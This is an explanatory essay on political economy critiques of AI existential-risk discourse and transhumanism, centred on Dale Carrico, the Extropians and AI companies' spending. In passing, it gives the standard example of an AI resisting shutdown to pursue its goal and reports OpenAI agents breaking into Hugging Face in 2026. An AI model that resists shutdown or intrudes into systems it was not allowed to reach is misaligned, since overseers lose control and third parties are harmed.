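# Does AI risk discourse serve the powerful? Political economy critiques of AI risk and transhumanism

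## What does the critique say, and about whom?

Some researchers, executives and campaigners warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. Political economy critics of these warnings ask who funds them, who gains from them and which policies they make easier to adopt. They argue that the gains go mainly to those who already hold power, including large technology companies, the military and the rich countries on either side of the North Atlantic.

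The rhetorician Dale Carrico made an early version of the argument in the 2000s, aimed at transhumanism. Many more people took it up after March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), another group of researchers who work on the dangers of AI replied that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and passed over harms the industry was already causing.

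### The ideas in dispute

AI existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the standard example, a company gives a very capable system a goal, and the system pursues it in a way nobody intended and resists being switched off because it could not reach the goal while off. AI risk discourse is the research, advocacy and public argument about such outcomes. Bristow and colleagues point out that researchers who study bias and discrimination also call a risk existential when it threatens a particular person or community.

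Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go far beyond present human limits on lifespan, intelligence and ability. For example, a transhumanist may hope to abolish ageing, not just treat the diseases of old age as most doctors hope to do. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and an organised movement formed in California in the 1980s. Some people in the movement later worked on AI risk, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and became one of the best-known writers on existential risk.

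Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. An effective altruist with $5,000 to donate would compare how many lives it would save if spent on malaria nets or given to the local hospital. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. *Views on AI aren't binary* gives a weaker version in its glossary, in which a person alive in the far future counts as much as a person alive today. Many longtermists move from the weaker version to the stronger one by calculating how many future lives are at stake. If ten trillion people might live in the future, then cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten million lives on average, which is more than any malaria programme could expect to save for the same money. This is why some effective altruists give to AI safety research.

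Neoliberalism is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neoliberalism* (2021) acknowledges that scholars disagree about the word. Drawing on Friedrich Hayek, Milton Friedman and James Buchanan, it defines neoliberalism as a political philosophy that favors firmly liberal and capitalist institutions, a constitutionally limited democracy and a modest welfare state. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Neoliberalism* defines it more broadly, as the desire to extend the market mechanism to all areas of life. Critics of AI risk discourse usually mean something close to the broader definition, a politics that extends markets and competition into more of social life and uses the state to protect them. With school vouchers, for example, the government still pays for schooling, but schools have to compete for pupils.

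Incumbents are the companies, states and groups that already hold economic or political power, and incumbency is their hold on that power. A rule can favour incumbents without mentioning them. For example, an established bank can afford compliance costs that would put a new lender out of business.

### From warning to power

The critique runs as a chain of five steps.

1. A warning of catastrophe makes AI look immensely powerful, and too difficult for lay people to judge.
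2. Authority passes to insiders, above all to the people who build the systems.
3. Exceptional and centralised measures begin to look reasonable, such as licences for developers or state control of the largest projects. (Scholars of international relations call this securitisation.)
4. The organisations able to carry out those measures gain. If they also bend the rules towards their own interests, economists speak of regulatory capture.
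5. Other claims lose ground, such as those of artists over copyright, workers over pay and neighbours over a data centre's use of water.

Each step needs its own evidence, because any of them could fail. People who come to think that AI could kill them may trust its makers less and may want a ban instead of licensing. A ban would leave the incumbents with nothing to sell. The March 2023 letter asked for a pause, which is hard to describe as benefiting the leading companies.

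Bristow and colleagues, who first posted their paper in December 2023, gave an early list of the ways AI companies benefit from talk of existential risk. Such talk is good publicity because it suggests that a company's products are powerful and sophisticated. It also helps with hiring by making the work sound important, attracts investment, and feeds an international race for the strongest systems. Most of the listed benefits concern regulation. Executives and technologists come to dominate the discussion of what the rules should be, and burdensome rules hold back smaller competitors. A company can publicly call for regulation of some future machine while its present products escape regulation and questions about copyright and surveillance are put off. Media companies gain too, because a dramatic story draws readers.

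The paper lists these charges but does not measure any of them. Its references for the list include a *Nature* editorial, a Politico investigation and a blog post. It withholds some other references to protect individuals, including the only one for its conclusion that well-meaning academics can unintentionally promote corporate interests. Earlier, the paper includes whether companies benefit from attention to existential risk among the questions on which people disagree. The charges are best read as hypotheses, most of them plausible.

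*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) is a recent and much angrier statement of the critique. It is about what they call techno-capitalism, roughly the economic order built around the big technology companies. They start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics, in which the press exaggerates a minor incident, public figures condemn some marginal group as a threat to society, experts prescribe remedies, and the new controls outlast the scare. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that AI reverses this pattern, because the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are raising the alarm about their own product. They write that announcing that a technology could destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power, inevitability, and, therefore, market value".

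According to the critique, if the danger is unprecedented and technical, insiders' expertise counts for more than democratic deliberation, and disputes over energy or working conditions become engineering problems. Governments then consider licences and compute thresholds, rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. These measures may raise barriers for small developers and open-source projects.

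Luccioni and LaCroix add to the older argument a point about the word "AI", which covers both a small program that looks for tumours in scans and a chatbot trained in a giant data centre. Protesters who attack "AI" as one thing therefore unintentionally help to spread the companies' picture of a single autonomous force. The paper's example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got into the AI platform Hugging Face. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents let a failure of corporate security pass for an unpredictable quirk of the machine, when ordinary cybersecurity and product safety law would have been enough to deal with it.

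The paper is a work of theory that collects no new data, and it argues some steps more carefully than others. It is cautious about regulation, saying that licences and thresholds "may" favour established laboratories, depending on their design. It is less cautious about the source of the alarm. It calls company leaders the primary proponents of catastrophic risk without counting anyone, although its own introduction mentions eminent researchers who give the same warning and open letters with thousands of signatures. The claim that other grievances lose ground to talk of extinction also fits poorly with some facts in the paper. Opposition to data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues of the November 2026 US midterm elections, and San Francisco, New York State and Thailand all temporarily halted construction. These grievances might have won more without that competition, but they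 clearly received political attention.

### Motive, effect and truth

Within a few pages, Luccioni and LaCroix assert that industry leaders encourage alarm for their own gain, that the alarm entrenches them, and that the risk itself is inflated. Many critics conflate these claims. The first is about motive (people warn because they gain), the second is about effect (warnings help incumbents, whatever anyone intends), and the third is about truth (the risk is unreal). Any one of them can be true even if the other two are false.

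Suppose the head of a large AI company tells a parliament that unlicensed AI could cause human extinction, and asks for a licensing law. She doesn't believe the warning and wants to keep smaller rivals out. The parliament ignores her, but the danger is real. In this case, the claim about motive is correct, and the claims about effect and truth are wrong.

In another version of the story, a university scientist who owns no shares takes her place and gives the same testimony. The scientist is sincere and right about the danger. This time the parliament passes the law, and only three companies can afford the licence. The warning has helped incumbents, though nobody meant it to and the risk is real. In a further version, the scientist is sincere but mistaken, and the parliament does not act on her testimony. The risk is not real, but she had no selfish motive and no incumbent gained.

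Philosophers who study ideology separate beliefs in much the same way: some are false, some help to sustain an unjust power, and some spring from a discreditable motive that the believers may not notice. A critic who proves that a laboratory profited from its own warnings has therefore not yet given a reason to think the danger imaginary, and a researcher who proves that the danger is real still has to answer the charge about effects. Bristow and colleagues keep these questions apart. They say that academics and campaigners can be "unintentionally promoting corporate interests", and they report that some critics want safety researchers to admit this "regardless of the validity of that concern".

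Still, the answer to one question can affect another. If the main reason to believe in a danger is the word of someone who profits from the belief, evidence about their motive is a good reason to give their word less weight, but not to discount an argument or experiment that other people can check. Whether the risk is real also changes how much the effects matter. A law that hands a market to three companies only does harm if the danger is imaginary, but if the danger is real, the law may be justified, or there may be a less harmful way to get the same protection.

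### The incumbents in late 2026

Those who warn about AI risk and those who stand to gain from the warnings are mostly different. The first group includes academics, nonprofits, donors from effective altruism and the heads of some AI laboratories. Critics say the second includes the laboratories, the technology giants that supply them with computing power, and the governments and armed forces that want what the laboratories produce. The laboratories are in both groups, which explains why so much of the critique is about them.

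Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the combined capital spending that five companies expect for 2026 at as much as $828 billion.

| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, including xAI | up to $88 billion |

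For comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year. The table's total covers capital spending of every kind, not only AI, but AI accounts for the growth. The top four rows add up to about $740 billion, whereas the four biggest spenders together spent just over $200 billion in 2024, according to Fortune's *Big tech hyperscalers will spend 700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026).

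Commitments for later years are larger still. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports a Bloomberg count of what Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to spend on data centres, leases, equipment and energy. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion. The count is rough because it mixes short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years, the companies report their figures differently, and some of the money is unrelated to data centres. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) describes a separate Morgan Stanley estimate, also of about $3 trillion, which covers seven companies, including the chip maker Nvidia, and counts only commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets. The two totals overlap, so they cannot be added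 together.

OpenAI and Anthropic are younger and smaller than these giants but closely tied to them. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a post on an engineering society's technology blog, puts the major cloud companies' order backlog at about $2 trillion and attributes more than half of it to the two labs. A rule that helped OpenAI or Anthropic grow would therefore help their suppliers too.

Companies this large have the means to influence policy, so the charge about effects is worth investigating, but their size does not show that warnings of extinction produced any of the growth. Four of the five companies in the table (all except Microsoft) spent more cash in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, and some are borrowing or raising money to continue. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors worried about this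 spending. Companies in that position need investors to believe that AI will be extraordinarily powerful. A warning of catastrophe might support that belief, but so might an ordinary forecast of profits, which is less likely to bring calls for a ban.

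## How did Dale Carrico argue against transhumanism?

Dale Carrico, a lecturer in rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, knew the transhumanists he criticised. From 2004 to 2008 he was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Nick Bostrom co-founded, and he argued with its other writers for years. He wanted everyone to have access to treatments that lengthen life or change the body, provided they chose them freely. But he objected that transhumanists talked about these treatments in a way that gave ordinary citizens less say over them and benefited incumbents.

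Carrico made his case mostly in short essays and blog posts, with a good deal of abuse (he usually called the movement the "Robot Cult"). Two of the essays appeared at the IEET in the autumn of 2007. His fullest political statement is a list of eight objections in *The political critique of superlativism*, published by the P2P Foundation, which Michel Bauwens started to promote cooperation between equals without a central authority. The page is undated but most likely comes from early 2009, judging by a dispute that February between Carrico and the transhumanist James Hughes, which grew out of a piece by Carrico that Bauwens had posted.

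### Three aims and their defenders

Carrico uses the term "superlative futurology" for talk about the future that is built on three aims. Superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human one. Superlongevity is a life of many centuries, through medicine or by copying a mind into a computer. Superabundance is an end to scarcity, which some transhumanists expected from tiny programmable machines able to make almost anything. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) matched these aims to the traditional attributes of God. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) widened superlongevity into "supercapacitation", which also covers enhanced abilities, and named the everyday concerns that he thought each aim had taken over.

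| Aim | Attribute of God | Everyday concern |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Knowing everything | Network security, usable software |
| Supercapacitation, including superlongevity | Being able to do anything | Medical research, access to healthcare |
| Superabundance | Perfect goodness | Public welfare when resources are scarce |

On this account, a promise of superintelligence gets its meaning from ordinary software and its emotional pull from religion. Carrico also thought transhumanism's aims were incoherent. Theologians have long struggled to explain how God can be free to do anything and yet know in advance everything that will happen, and a godlike humanity would face the same problem. This objection only works against someone who wants unlimited powers. People can aim to build a machine that outdoes every human chemist without needing it to be omniscient. The likeness to religion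 may explain why people find superintelligence attractive, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible, just as thousands of years of stories about winged men didn't show that aeroplanes were impossible.

The transhumanist Giulio Prisco defended the aims in 2007, and that November the IEET published Carrico's reply, with long extracts from Prisco. Prisco argued that since nothing is supernatural, bodies and minds must be machines that science can in principle understand, copy and improve. He believed he was the information encoded in his brain, and concluded that people would one day move their personalities into longer-lasting hardware. He guessed this would happen by the end of this century or during the next. That was too late for him, so he signed up to have his body frozen at death.

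Carrico answered that a machine is something somebody devised, and that science studies many things nobody devised, including organisms. He argued that calling the body a machine assumes what Prisco needed to prove, that somebody could devise a better one. He added that information needs a physical carrier, so a self made of information might not survive a change of carrier, and that freezing could ruin a brain beyond repair even if there are no souls.

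These are good objections to the claim that uploading follows from a scientific outlook, though they don't show that uploading is impossible. Carrico complained that Prisco had ignored his five actual charges. He held that superlative talk is sensational enough to spoil public debate, stirs up irrational fears and fantasies, produces undemocratic groups with the habits of a faith, suits incumbents "whatever the professed politics" of the people who engage in it, and displays in exaggerated form what is wrong with mainstream ideas of development. Most of these charges concern the effects of such talk, whereas Prisco had defended the possibility of uploading. Prisco's forecast does fit badly with Carrico's picture of believers who expect heaven any day now, because he thought the technology would come too late for him and was making a bet, perhaps a poor one, on the small chance that being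 frozen would work.

Michael Anissimov, another transhumanist writer, gladly accepted Carrico's description. He said that the three aims summed up what people want and need, and that they were hard to reach but seemingly inevitable if civilisation kept progressing. He also argued that making a new technology available to someone was the first step towards making it available to everyone. Carrico replied that if Anissimov only meant better medicine, software and manufacturing, nearly everybody already agreed with him and he didn't need a movement. If he meant something else, he was borrowing the prestige of those fields for a project that the people working in them did not share. Carrico thought that stating such goals showed which group a person belonged to but did not help anyone doing laboratory work.

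The dilemma leaves out that hopes about the future can affect which ordinary science gets funded. A research council with a fixed budget may have to choose between work on one cancer and work on the biology of ageing, which contributes to many diseases. Someone who hopes to abolish ageing may choose differently from someone who doesn't. Anissimov's remark about someone and everyone is easier to attack, because nothing guarantees that a treatment for the rich will reach the poor. Much of Carrico's political argument is about who gets to decide whether it does.

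Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, conceded more in *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude* (Cannon, 2008). He called Carrico better acquainted with transhumanism than any other opponent he knew of, but did not share Carrico's "faith in human finitude". Cannon expected open-ended progress, with neither absolute limits nor an absolute escape from them. Carrico replied that finitude required no faith, since everything people perceive has limits. He did not object to a hope like Cannon's as a private matter, if believers kept it as separate from science and policy as church is from state.

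In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, Cannon (2009) agreed with Carrico that superlative talk was "nonsensical and practically detrimental" but denied that transhumanism depended on it. He also argued that the qualities Carrico called cult-like gave some ideologies their power, because a religious attitude lasts where a moderate one gives way to apathy. Cannon thus accepted much of Carrico's description but disputed whether it was a cause for concern.

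### "Technology" without people in it

Carrico's main political argument starts from the claim, made in the 2013 essay, that there is no such thing as technology in general. There are particular tools and techniques, which particular people pay for, make, sell, repair and suffer from. Some develop quickly while others stall or vanish. For example, a politician who says she is "for technology" has not said whether she supports cheap insulin or cameras that recognise faces in a crowd.

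Talking about technology in general also hides decisions. For example, "technology is transforming work" leaves out the employers who decide how work changes. Carrico thinks "technology" has become what the French critic Roland Barthes called a myth, speech that makes a political arrangement look natural.

He treats progress the same way. All progress is progress towards some end, and people disagree about ends. Years of exam drill may raise a child's marks but dull her curiosity. Cosmetic surgery may bring a face closer to the current fashion but remove what made it distinctive. Transhumanists who call such changes "enhancement" write as if everyone agreed that the changes were improvements. Carrico quotes C. S. Lewis, who warned in the 1940s that what people call man's power over nature is a power that some men hold and may or may not share.

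Carrico argues that presenting a choice as neutral or inevitable helps incumbents, because they can stay on the course they set without having to defend it. Those whose aims would be unpopular if stated openly gain most. His best examples come from ordinary politics. In 2012 the head of ExxonMobil called climate change "an engineering problem", which replaces a dispute about who should stop burning oil with waiting for engineers to find a solution. Carrico also says that US senators cited forecasts of ever longer lives when they proposed raising the ages for retirement and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, although working people's lives had not lengthened nearly as much as the senators claimed. He gives a reference for the Exxon remark, but he names no senator and gives no figures on life expectancy.

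The examples make the mechanism believable, but they don't show that it always favours conservatives, and Carrico says only that it tends to. Claims of inevitability have also served people with little power. Marxist parties, for example, told factory workers for generations that history was on their side.

James Hughes, a sociologist who helped found the IEET, denied that transhumanism had to serve the right. He called its left wing technoprogressivism. This wing wanted measures such as a basic income so that automation would free people from work without impoverishing them. Hughes traced the whole movement to the Enlightenment and welcomed liberals, conservatives, greens and anarchists into it. Carrico agreed about basic income and had defended it alongside Hughes on a conference panel in 2005. But he said that very few transhumanists supported it, while nearly all of them believed in some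 version of the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. Hughes had described the Singularity as the concern of a subculture.

The breadth of the coalition bothered Carrico more. A socialist and a free-marketeer who both favour "technology" want different machines, with different owners and uses. If they campaign together and postpone those disagreements, they leave the present owners in charge, and Hughes's own politics, however sincere, could not prevent that.

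Carrico had no figures on what transhumanists believed, and people who sympathised with him saw the movement differently. Bauwens (2009), in *trashing transhumanism*, thought that the World Transhumanist Association was by then mostly centre-left and that extreme libertarians no longer dominated the movement. A writer in The New Atlantis, a journal that is itself critical of transhumanism, objected that a wish for biological enhancement defines transhumanists better than robots and AI do. The writer also called Carrico's comparison of transhumanism to a cult mostly wrong, and said that his fondness for it made him sound as insular as his targets.

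Bauwens later came partly round to Carrico's view, telling him in *Transhumanism and Adorno* (Bauwens, 2010) that he too saw no potential in transhumanists as a movement, though he would keep working with individual transhumanists. Carrico says he popularised the label "technoprogressive", but by 2015 he considered the people who used it unreliable allies, too ready to excuse inequality as something progress would eventually fix.

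### An extreme form of ordinary forecasting

Carrico thought transhumanism was marginal and often silly, but he gave it years of attention because he believed it exaggerated what respectable forecasters do every day, which made their assumptions easier to see.

Carrico uses "mainstream futurology" to mean the forecasts in World Bank reports, think-tank papers, boardroom presentations and TED talks. A forecaster picks out a trend and writes scenarios from it. Carrico says that trends are stories people construct after the fact, and that forecasters who project them forwards are giving instructions disguised as descriptions. Even when forecasters offer four scenarios, he argues, they are offering a few choices from a menu "provided by already established actors". For example, a city council might receive four scenarios for driverless cars but none in which the city builds trams.

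Carrico calls futurology "the authoritative expression of neoliberalism". In his view, the forecasters' future and the economists' market are nearly the same thing, because both appear as forces that people must adapt to, invest in and bet on, rather than as things they could vote on. He argues that transhumanists take this thinking further. They extend the face-cream advertisement's promise of younger skin to an end to ageing, and those who hope to upload themselves extend the financier's preference for trading over making things to a preference for digital over bodily life. Carrico sees this as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that discredits a premise by showing that it leads to absurdity. In *every futurism is retro futurism*, Carrico (2016) still described futurology as "the quintessential neoliberal/neoconservative discourse", and pointed to its corporate politics, its military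 history and its resemblance to marketing.

This argument is too quick as a *reductio*, which needs the absurd conclusion to follow from the ordinary premise. Nothing in a World Bank growth forecast implies that anybody will upload a mind. Carrico has found a resemblance between such forecasts and transhumanism, but Soviet planners, who did not rely on markets, also used forecasts and treated the future as settled. The habit of presenting choices as inevitable is therefore older and wider than neoliberalism, even if neoliberals have made great use of it.

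He also worried about the movement's influence. In *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, an undated P2P Foundation post that quotes him at length, he says that most reactionary movements of the modern era began as marginal groups of young white men who were certain they held the keys to history. This is weak evidence that transhumanism would spread, because most marginal groups stay marginal. His better argument was that the movement's simple, dramatic stories suited journalists, as well as incumbents who wanted to appear uniquely well informed about what was coming. He was right at least about the spread, since within about 15 years the heads of leading AI companies were talking publicly about superintelligence and extinction.

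### Accelerating change

The fifth objection on the P2P Foundation list is that transhumanists endorse "elite-technocratic circumventions of stakeholder deliberation", meaning that they want experts to settle questions without the people affected. Carrico says their usual excuse is that change is accelerating and ordinary people cannot understand it.

He thinks people who talk about acceleration are often describing the social instability caused by finance-led globalisation, as it feels to those who do relatively well out of it. He has in mind "North Atlantic consumers", mostly white, male, prosperous and highly educated, who in his view make up most of the transhumanist movement. Suppose a company closes a factory in Ohio, moves production abroad and sells its phones more cheaply. A worker who loses her job sees a decision by the company's directors, while an engineer in California who owns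 shares in the company sees better phones every year and a rising share price, and may well conclude that technology is speeding up.

Carrico denies that technology as a whole is accelerating, since he thinks there is no such whole. But in 2013 he allowed that some lines of research "seem to be accelerating for now". This part of his argument does not refute the narrower claim that AI is accelerating.

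Carrico may be right about who feels the acceleration, though he cites no survey. But who holds a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. Most geologists are well educated and comfortably off, and this doesn't make them wrong about the age of rocks. A group's narrow membership is a better reason to doubt its priorities than its factual claims. People who already have clean water and a pension may rank death from old age higher among the world's problems than others would.

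Carrico is also right to reject the inference that experts should rule because technology is changing quickly. If a technology is changing quickly and many people will have to live with the results, that could just as well be a reason to slow down and consult more of them, which is close to what the signatories of the March 2023 letter asked for. Following the political theorist Hannah Arendt, Carrico holds that scientists must explain their work clearly enough for everyone else to judge what is at stake, however much this delays them. But the list has no quotation or example of a transhumanist proposing to bypass the public, so the charge of elitism rests on Carrico's word.

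### Existential risk and the war on terror

Carrico's sixth objection is that transhumanists increasingly rely on talk of existential risk. He says this talk is related to "war on terror" rhetoric and makes such rhetoric worse, and that it comes with a preference for remedies that favour "incumbency over democracy". He means remedies that benefit large companies, the armed forces and the broadcast media at the expense of people who organise among themselves.

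Carrico doesn't spell out the likeness to the war on terror, but it is not hard to reconstruct. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government argued that another attack could be so terrible that even a small chance of one justified surveillance, detention and war. Much of the evidence was secret, so the public had to trust the agencies that assessed it. The same reasoning becomes more powerful when the threat is human extinction, because no loss could be greater. In his other P2P Foundation text, Carrico says that talk of existential risk steers debate towards "corporate-militarist avenues", such as geoengineering, gigantic infrastructure and a centrally coordinated response.

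None of these examples involves AI. Geoengineering is very large-scale technical intervention in the climate, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Only a state or a very large organisation could do this, whereas millions of people can insulate their homes or vote for a carbon tax. The example shows fairly well how the choice of remedy can shift power to states and large organisations even when everyone agrees about the danger.

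Carrico's objection has a limit. In the same text, he warns of "unprecedented planetary catastrophe", meaning climate change, the exhaustion of resources and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. So he objects to warnings he thinks fanciful and to remedies that only the powerful can carry out, not to all warnings of disaster. Someone who warns about AI and calls for a public moratorium, or for strict liability when AI does damage, may be wrong for other reasons, but is not proposing a remedy like geoengineering.

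Hughes had drawn a nearly opposite lesson from the same trend. In his account, transhumanists who took catastrophic risks seriously began working on regulation and security policy, which weakened the anti-government right within the movement. Both men could be correct, because a growing state hurts free-marketeers but may benefit the army.

The war on terror also operated on a much larger scale, with intelligence agencies and invasions behind it, while only a few small institutes were doing existential risk research in 2009. So Carrico could only have been describing what talk of existential risk might do if powerful people took it up. Later evidence is needed to judge whether the armed forces have since benefited from fears about AI.

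### Close reading as evidence

Carrico relies on close reading throughout, and he words his claims cautiously. He writes that superlative talk "conduces" to the benefit of incumbents or "lends itself" to their purposes, but he doesn't trace a law, contract or budget back to a transhumanist text. Close reading is the right way to show that a phrase like "accelerating change" conceals a decision, but showing that the phrase changed a decision requires examining that decision and comparing it with one that people reached without such talk.

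Carrico also leaves the futurologists he interprets little room to correct him. In the 2013 essay, he writes that it is usually "neither here nor there" if they reject his account of them. A literary critic could say the same about novelists, but Hughes is making a factual claim when he says that concern about catastrophe pushed transhumanists towards regulation, and his testimony is some evidence for it.

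### What the AI of 2026 changes

Carrico assumed that powerful AI was far off and that the idea perhaps made no sense. On the P2P Foundation page he dismissed talk of superintelligent AI as "non-existing non-proximate not-exactly coherent handwaving". In 2013 he wrote that AI's champions had always been wrong in their predictions, and that the brain was more like a gland than a computer. Many futurists relied on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Carrico thought they might as well expect superintelligence from a growing pile of sand or abacuses.

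Advances in AI have made this outdated. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

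None of these systems is godlike, but the argument for AI risk only requires systems that are capable enough to do serious damage and hard enough to control. Carrico's complaint that AI researchers ignored the bodily and social side of intelligence may still be fair about human minds, but it was a poor guide to what machines without bodies would be able to do. He was half right about the abacuses, since extra transistors were not enough on their own. People also had to invent training methods, gather data and spend enormous sums. But a vast increase in computation was one of the main ingredients.

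The money supports another part of Carrico's case. AI is arriving because a few companies chose it and are paying for it, not because of some law of nature. The claim that "AI is coming whether we like it or not" still hides the people bringing it, and his distinction between technology and actual technologies applies as well to chatbots as it did to nanomachines. His insistence that the public should judge what is at stake also still applies, and more capable AI makes that judgment more pressing and possibly more difficult.

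Carrico's charge of distraction has weakened more than his other arguments. He said that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from real problems, such as malware and network security. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a failure of both network security and AI control. Worry about powerful AI can still crowd out other concerns, such as pay or copyright, but critics now have to show this by measuring attention, and can no longer point out that the machines do not exist. Carrico's accusation of religious faith also no longer fits people who expect very capable AI, though it still fits those who expect to be revived after being frozen.

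Carrico's argument about existential risk depended more than his wording suggests on the old premise that the danger was a fantasy. That premise let him reject any remedy that strengthened the army or a handful of companies without asking what the remedy might prevent. His question about who gains is as good as it was in 2009, but his answer to what should be done has lost its main support, because he never compared remedies for a danger he did not believe in.

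Carrico considered what would happen if he was wrong and something like machine intelligence did arrive. He wrote that its politics would come out of many small struggles among the people it affected, and that abstract arguments among futurologists years in advance would not clarify any of them. The first prediction has held up well, as lawsuits over copyright and local campaigns against data centres show, but the second was too sweeping. Early writers on AI risk asked how people could keep control of a capable system that pursues its goal in ways nobody intended, and engineers who release AI agents now face that question in their work.

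## Is transhumanism a neoliberal politics?

Carrico called futurology an expression of neoliberalism and thought transhumanists took it to an extreme, but he argued mainly from resemblances. Transhumanists have written a good deal about markets, property and the state, and historians have now studied much of it. The organised movement began among free-market libertarians in California, but the ideas are some sixty years older, and their first famous advocates were socialists who wanted to abolish capitalism.

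### The Californian Ideology

The best-known early critique of Silicon Valley's politics is *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995), written by two members of the Hypermedia Research Centre at the University of Westminster in London. It describes a mixture of cybernetics (the study of how machines and living things regulate themselves through feedback), free-market economics and hippie libertarianism. Barbrook and Cameron found this mixture in *Wired* magazine and among West Coast programmers and entrepreneurs.

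In May 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against hippies who had occupied a park in Berkeley, and one man died. By the 1990s, heirs of both sides agreed that computer networks would set everyone free. Those on the left expected online communities to give information away and do without corporations, while those on the right expected an electronic marketplace where anybody could become an entrepreneur. If technology was bound to bring freedom, nobody had to choose between these hopes, and political debate about the future seemed pointless.

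Barbrook and Cameron responded by citing the history of computing. In a longer version of the essay, they point out that the US government paid for nearly all of the internet's development in its first twenty years. IBM built its first programmable digital computer because the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. When Japanese companies threatened to take over the American microchip market, California's libertarian entrepreneurs were happy to join a cartel organised by the state. In France, the nationalised telephone company built up the Minitel network by giving away terminals, which gave businesses and community groups enough users to offer their own services.

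This history counts against the view that free markets created Silicon Valley, but it has little to do with transhumanism. The shorter version of the essay mentions transhumanists once, in a complaint that European artists and academics were copying the philosophy of the West Coast's "Extropian cult". Later critics have tied the essay more closely to transhumanism. Lockhart (2025), for instance, treats it as a genealogy of the movement in *Transhumanism as Capitalist Continuity*.

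In Schneider's interview *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023), Barbrook says that he and Cameron wrote the essay to promote a new master's course and were too busy to do research in the Bay Area, so they relied on books, magazines and the internet. The Extropians' own writings are a better source on their politics.

### What the Extropians wanted

The British philosopher Max More and Tom W. Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, when both were students at the University of Southern California. They meant the word as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. An institute and a busy mailing list followed.

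*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) sets out five principles. Four concern expansion, self-transformation, optimism and technology. The fifth is "spontaneous order", a phrase the Extropians took from Friedrich Hayek. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* describes explaining this idea as his life's work. A spontaneous order is a pattern that arises from many separate decisions without anybody designing it. If frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price goes up, and millions of people drink a little less coffee without hearing about the frost. Hayek argued that no planner could collect all the scattered knowledge that such prices reflect.

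More repeats this argument and goes further. He holds that the free market embodies spontaneous order, and that society is evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system in which autonomous agents share power and the economy coordinates their plans. Few neoliberal politicians would include democracy in that list. The first ten books he recommends include Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues that private firms could replace the state. He also rejects "central control by self-proclaimed experts". This fits badly with Carrico's charge that transhumanists wanted experts to bypass the public, because the Extropians wanted the market to do that.

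Subscribers to the mailing list argued about this. In August 1996, one objected that some spontaneous orders might not fit the Extropian ideal, so the phrase should not always stand for something good. Eric Watt Forste replied that a concept so recent made sense only within the tradition it came from, which was mostly Hayek's. In another message, More wrote that free markets produce better results than any other known system, and that he saw no way to determine what a good result is except through the free choices of people making contracts. The second claim makes the first impossible to test, because if a good result is whatever people freely contract for, no evidence about poverty or pollution could count against the market.

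Many Extropians wanted far less government than Hayek did. In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), a history of transhumanist ideas about world order, Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier report that some accepted a minimal state, but most hoped to privatise the police, national defence and money until no state remained. The Extropian Tom Bell proposed a settlement in international waters, with free trade and offshore banking. More Extropians expected the Earth to remain "statist" and looked to colonies in space.

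"Neoliberal" therefore describes them only loosely, since neoliberals rely on the state to protect markets. An official designing a school voucher scheme and someone planning to live on a platform at sea may have read the same economists, but they want different things from government.

*The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) replaced the 1996 version's "spontaneous order" with "open society" and no longer attached Extropians to any economic structure as an ultimate end. The 1996 text credited "the market price system" with encouraging conservation and innovation, while nearly the same sentence in 1998 credits "an effective economic system". The document still prefers exchange to compulsion and distrusts coercive political solutions, so its politics hadn't changed much. But More was able to remove much of the economics and leave the goals of longer lives, enhanced minds and migration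 into space almost unchanged.

### How a choice could become a requirement

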